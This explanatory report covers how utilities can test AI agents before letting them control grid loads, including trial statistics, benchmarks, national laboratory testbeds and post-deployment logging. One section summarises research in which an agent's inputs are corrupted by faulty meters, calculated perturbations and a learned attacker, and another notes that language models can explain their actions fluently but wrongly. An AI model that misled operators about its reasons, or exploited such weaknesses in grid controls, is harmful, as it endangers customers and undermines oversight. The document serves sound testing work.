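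A simulator responds to the agent's actions, and past failures are a good source of scenarios to test in it: a forecast multiplied by 1,000, three voltage dips within a minute, or demand response that was promised but can't be delivered. A hardware-in-the-loop test then connects real control devices to the simulated grid. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has a test bed for this kind of work, and its listed uses include managing peak load for the utility Holy Cross Energy.

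In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data, and its decisions are logged but not carried out. This tests single decisions better than sequences of them, because the agent's earlier decisions don't affect the grid. If operators cut load at 17:05, the agent's 17:10 decision is based on the grid after that cut, even if the agent had decided against it.

At the sixth stage, the agent might control 1 MW at one warehouse for up to 15 minutes, with an on-site timer that restores power regardless of the agent's commands. The action is reversible only because it is short, since restarting the compressors would not save food that had already thawed. The utility could then move to 5 MW and later to 20 MW, and go back a step after a failure.

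### How many clean trials are enough

A pass condition such as "no harmful proposal" means little without a number of trials. If an agent fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

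If an agent completes 500 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a 0.6% failure rate would mean about 630 failures a year. The agent's actual failure rate may be far lower, but 500 trials are too few to establish that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a year the bound allows |
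|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 27,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 630 |
| 8,640 (30 days in shadow mode) | 0.035% | 36 |
| 105,120 (one year) | 0.003% | 3 |
| 315,000 (three years) | 0.001% | 1 |

Showing that an agent fails less than once a year takes about 315,000 trials without a failure, or about 500,000 if it fails once.

The formula assumes independent trials, and decisions five minutes apart are nothing like independent. The weather, the load and the state of the network have hardly changed. If testers run $m$ trials on each day and the outcomes of trials on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$, a rough estimate of the number of independent trials is

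$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 500 trials include 20 from each of 25 days and $\rho$ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 48 independent trials, which raises the upper bound from 0.6% to about 6%.

Rare weather makes the problem worse. A freeze that comes once in ten years on average has a 74% chance of not occurring during a three-year test. The agent could pass all 315,000 trials and still fail repeatedly on the first morning when every heat pump switches to backup heating.

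Stress sampling avoids this problem by testing dangerous conditions far more often than they occur. Suppose such conditions account for 0.1% of decisions, or about 105 a year. Random sampling would take about a million trials to include 1,000 of them. If testers instead simulate 1,000 directly and the agent passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is 0.3%, or about 0.3 failures a year. Ordinary conditions still need their own trials. The simulated storms must also resemble real ones and differ from each other, since 1,000 small variations on one storm are closer to one trial than to 1,000.

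Enforcing operating limits with a separate check, such as a power-flow calculation, reduces the testing an agent needs. If the check stops 99% of harmful actions, about one gets through for every 100 the agent proposes. Showing that the agent proposes fewer than 100 a year takes about 3,150 trials with no harmful proposals, instead of 315,000. Showing that the check stops 99% takes about 300 harmful proposals, and it must catch them all. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. This reduction in testing disappears if the agent and the check rely on the same wrong data.

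Limits also reduce the cost of each remaining failure. If 630 failures a year each cause one household $200 worth of discomfort, the total is $126,000, which an aggregator could refund.

### Robustness and resilience on a simulated grid

A count of failures doesn't show how close the agent came to failing or how well it recovered. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) propose measures of both in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, a paper from the European AI4REALNET project. They wanted to fill a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness. They studied a reinforcement-learning agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid, mostly by switching equipment at substations.

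They corrupted the agent's inputs and left the grid itself alone. Robustness is then how well the agent performs despite the corruption. Let $R_k$ be its reward at step $k$ with true inputs and $R'_k$ its reward with corrupted ones, and let $a_k$ and $a'_k$ be its actions. Two of the measures are

$$\text{reward lost} = \sum_k R_k - \sum_k R'_k, \qquad \text{decisions changed} = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[a'_k \neq a_k]$$

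where $\mathbf{1}$ counts one each time the actions differ. Others are the number of steps before the grid fails and the reward earned per action, which falls when the agent takes needless actions.

Resilience is how quickly the agent recovers. If the corruption starts at time $h_p$, reward reaches its lowest point at $h_{\min}$ and its highest later point at $h_{\max}$, then

$$\text{decline time} = h_{\min} - h_p, \qquad \text{recovery time} = h_{\max} - h_{\min}$$

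The area between the two reward curves combines the depth of the loss with its duration.

Tjhay and colleagues tried three ways of corrupting the readings an agent receives. The mildest imitates faulty meters. At each step there is a set chance that one reading becomes zero or drifts from its true value, and the fault lasts half an hour on average. The second changes all the readings at every step by up to 10%, in directions calculated to mislead the agent. Earlier research found that ordinary grid software could not detect changes of that size. In the third, another learning program chooses when and how to attack.

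| Corruption | Steps survived, against true inputs | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Average decline | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty meters, 20% chance of a new error per step | About 95% | 6.1 | 40 hours | 44 hours |
| Calculated changes of up to 10% | Over 90% | 1.7 | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| Learned attacker | Under 30% | 53.4 | 35 hours | 43 hours |

The agent handled random errors well but performed badly against an attacker that had learned to exploit it. A utility that tested only random meter faults would have approved an agent that an attacker could defeat. But the attacks were also stronger than the random errors, because the attacker could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A simple plausibility check might catch some of those.

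The recovery times differed little across the three kinds of corruption, even though one of them cut survival by more than two-thirds. This is probably because a run that ends in grid failure has no recovery to measure. A test with a pass mark for recovery time therefore needs one for survival as well.

The averages come from 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps (28 days) each. That makes up to about 282,000 decisions, close to the 315,000 in the earlier calculation, but only 35 separate episodes. Tjhay and colleagues leave pass marks to future work, in which they would set them with the people responsible for the grid.

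### What benchmarks show about language-model agents

For agents built on language models, researchers have published several benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. PowerAgentBench consists of two of them. In the first, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked agents which pairs of simultaneous line failures would be worst on a standard 39-bus grid. There were 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could check 80 of them with an exact calculation and then had to submit a ranked list of 20. The score was

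$$\frac{|\,\text{submitted} \cap \text{checked} \cap \text{true worst 20}\,|}{20}$$

so an agent got no credit for a correct guess that it hadn't checked.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional script that ranks pairs by how heavily loaded their lines already are | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best language model did worse than a simple script, and its results varied widely across the eight operating conditions. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually didn't submit a list. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer, although all had a tool for adjusting generators.

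Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's checked and submitted list. The test counts 52 pairs as dangerous, but the list has room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32 of them, or 62%. A utility would need a longer list before it could set a useful pass mark.

The second benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), concerns how a grid behaves in the seconds after a fault. Each AI model attempted two tasks ten times each. In the first, the agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four permitted settings, with five attempts to pass eight tests. In the second, it had to identify the three worst of ten short circuits, simulate them, recognise that one made the grid unstable and evaluate permitted remedies.

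| Model | Solar-plant repair | Short-circuit screening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8 for repair, 4.7 for screening) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Not tested | 0 of 10 |

Ten clean runs leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and nine out of ten leave one of 39%, so the gap between those two scores means very little. Because the ten runs repeated the same case, they show how consistent a model is on one plant or one list of faults, not how well it would do on another. Most of the failures by Haiku and Qwen were errors in operating the simulation software rather than in judging the faults. The quickest model took a median of nearly six minutes to complete the screening, too long for a five-minute dispatch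 interval.

Agents do better on broader tests. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of task, from setting relays to scheduling batteries, and generates fresh cases from a private random seed so that no model can have seen them in training. An agent running GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to all 41 fresh cases. However, the cases are small, and passing all 41 still leaves an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate. Weaker models made serious errors, including a fault current a thousand times too small. In *PowerBench* (2026), another set of tasks, leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several at once. In many of those failures, the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed, so more data would not have helped.

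Trashchenkov also found a mistake in the scoring. The three main agents all correctly traced a fault to the same section of a line, but the scoring program marked them wrong. The program that supplied reference answers used the same faulty function as the scoring program, so the two had always agreed. A utility that writes its own tests could make the same mistake, so its engineers should work out the answer by hand when several different agents fail a test in the same way.

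These are all analysis tasks. A good score suggests that an agent is worth testing in a simulator with faults and bad data, but no agent in these benchmarks switched a real load. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the June scores are a poor guide to what a utility could buy today.

### A voltage controller from simulation to Lubbock

Sandia National Laboratories has taken AI controls through most of the physical stages. The work began with simulations of a wind-energy test site in Lubbock, Texas. In *Reactive Power Control for Fast-Acting Voltage Regulation of Distributed Wind Turbines*, Jimenez-Aparicio and Darbali-Zamora (2023) trained a reinforcement-learning controller to keep every voltage on the site's network within 2% of normal. It did so by adjusting one turbine's reactive power every 50 milliseconds. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that supports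 voltage without delivering energy.

Training used 520 simulated episodes of 200 seconds each, and testing used another 80. In one longer run, solar output dropped and then load jumped. The controller prevented a violation of the US voltage standard that would otherwise have lasted about 50 seconds.

Eighty episodes at that speed contain 320,000 decisions, slightly more than the 315,000 needed to show fewer than one failure a year for an agent that acts every five minutes. But the simulations were based on site records covering 47 minutes of wind, 59 minutes of load and 83 minutes of sunshine, so all those decisions tested the controller on little more than an hour of real weather.

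Both engineers also worked on the later field system, which coordinates many devices. Sandia National Laboratories has not described it as the same software as the earlier system. In Sandia's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, Darbali-Zamora explains that simulations miss communication problems. The team therefore connected the controls to commercial inverters, the electronics that link batteries and solar panels to the grid, and used a real-time simulator to supply changing grid conditions. This let them see whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late.

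The first field site was the wind facility, and the second was a microgrid at Texas Tech University that includes a data centre. The team ran the system for a full day with the controller on and another with it off. Voltage there typically runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target, though Sandia doesn't say by how much.

One day with the controller on and one with it off demonstrate the controller but barely test its effect, because a change in sunshine or in the data centre's work could produce a similar difference. Switching it on and off on randomly chosen days for two months would give about 30 days of each and a usable estimate of the effect. The controller also manages voltage through inverters and doesn't curtail load, so the trial can't be used to assess the risk of spoiled food or rebounds in demand. The order of testing is still a good model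 for software that curtails load.

### Testing programmes at the national laboratories

Few utilities could repeat Sandia's programme. Stewart and colleagues note that large utilities can use their own test beds and research partners, while small ones tend to buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to get vendors to change them. Shared testing would help small utilities most, and the US government has begun to pay for it.

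| Programme | What it offers | What its announcement contains |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGR, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025 | Voluntary testing of AI for grid operations | Findings from a first workshop; test procedures still to come |
| AMARANTH, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025 | Research on the safety and resilience of grid AI | Aims and funding source |
| Mjölnir, Department of Energy, April 2026 | Attacks on AI models that users upload | Description of the tests, no results |
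| Stormbreaker, Department of Energy, July 2026 | Tests of language models and agents in many configurations | Description of two methods, no results |

None of the four announcements offers certification or sets a pass mark for controlling equipment. A vendor could truthfully tell a utility that its product had been through one of these programmes without showing that the product can dispatch load safely.

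Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many vendors at the workshop acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they were eager to sell. The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, so it could eventually test an agent on real high-voltage equipment without risk to customers.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that users of the Mjölnir testbed can measure how easily an attacker could make a model misbehave or reveal private data, and can compare models. A utility choosing between two forecasting models could learn which is less vulnerable and by how much, but even that model might not be secure enough.

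Stormbreaker extends this work to agents, whose behaviour depends on much more than the model. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In one, configuration transfer, testers change one or more components, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. Suppose an agent picks the wrong circuit on two of 200 simulated evenings. Testers replace its mapping tool, keep everything else the same and repeat the 200 evenings. If the agent now picks the wrong circuit on 14, the new tool almost certainly caused the increase.

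Changing one component at a time makes it clear which change caused a problem, but misses problems caused by combinations. A new prompt and a new tool, for example, may each be harmless alone but cause trouble together. An agent with five components and three versions of each has 243 possible configurations, and testing a starting configuration plus every single-component change from it covers only 11 of them.

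In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the agent fails. They could remove 5% of the meter readings, then 10%, then 20%. If the agent first fails at 20%, the utility might require it to hand over control whenever more than 5% of readings are missing. Testers should repeat each level many times, because an agent that passes once at 10% may still fail one time in five at that level. They also need to combine difficulties, since a storm can remove meter readings, slow communications and raise demand at once.

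### After approval

Test results apply to the version of the agent tested and the conditions of the test. Once the agent is in service, the utility needs to know when the version or the conditions have changed and, after a mistake, be able to work out what happened.

According to the expert whom Wilden quoted in October 2026, most utilities couldn't establish afterwards which data an AI system had used, what steps it had taken or why it had taken them. A utility that doesn't record this information can't use it to justify giving an agent more authority.

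*The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies, as well as on models that can give different outputs for the same input. A decision log for the warehouses should therefore hold more than the agent's inputs. It should include the readings, proposal, check result, command and metered response, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and each tool call with its reply. PowerAgentBench-SS already keeps much of this for every run. At 100 kilobytes per decision, a year of decisions made every five minutes would take up about 10.5 gigabytes.

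The agent's reasons are harder to record. A language model can explain its action fluently but wrongly, and Trashchenkov excludes such explanations from scoring. Investigators can learn more by rerunning the logged case many times, changing one input at a time, to see which changes alter the decision.

The log also makes it possible to detect drift, a gradual change in the grid or its customers that makes the agent less accurate. Suppose that in the tests the warehouses delivered 0.2 MW less than the agent predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 1 MW. Over the latest 36 events, the average shortfall is 0.8 MW. If nothing had changed, an average that high would be

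$$z = \frac{0.8 - 0.2}{1/\sqrt{36}} = 3.6$$

standard errors above normal, which would very rarely happen by chance. Perhaps one warehouse has installed new compressors. An alarm set at $z = 3$ would prompt someone to find out. Averages react slowly to rare events, so the agent should also hand over control whenever an input falls outside the range covered in testing.

To be able to take over from the agent, the utility should keep the last approved version ready to run, along with a fixed schedule that needs no AI, and practise switching to each. Rolling back the software doesn't restore power to warehouses that are already off, so the utility also needs a current list of them.

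An agent should be tested as a new one whenever its model, prompt or tools change. Trashchenkov ran four language models in two harnesses, the software that supplies a model with its instructions and tools. All four scored lower in the second harness, and one fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score came from a single run, and the second harness was designed for editing code. Still, a drop that large could make a usable agent dangerous, even with the same model.

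After an edit to a prompt, the utility can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 saved cases, including the extreme ones, and have engineers review only the cases in which they disagree, since repeating all seven stages every time would be impractical. If the versions disagree on 120 cases, the review takes a few days. An agent that gets a new tool for sending commands should also return to the hardware laboratory, and one that gets a new model should spend time in shadow mode and restart with limited authority. The count of clean trials also restarts with a new model, so a utility that accepts one every month can collect only about 8,640 shadow decisions with each version.

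A vendor may update an agent's model without asking the utility. Zhang and colleagues warn that updates to models hosted by their developers can change an agent's sequence of actions even when the task stays the same. A utility's contract should therefore let it keep an approved version for a stated period and require notice of any update. NERC's six-year interval for testing most remedial action schemes suits relays that stay the same for decades, but an agent could go through dozens of versions between tests. Even without an update, the utility should rerun its saved cases every few months, adding the latest storms and equipment failures.
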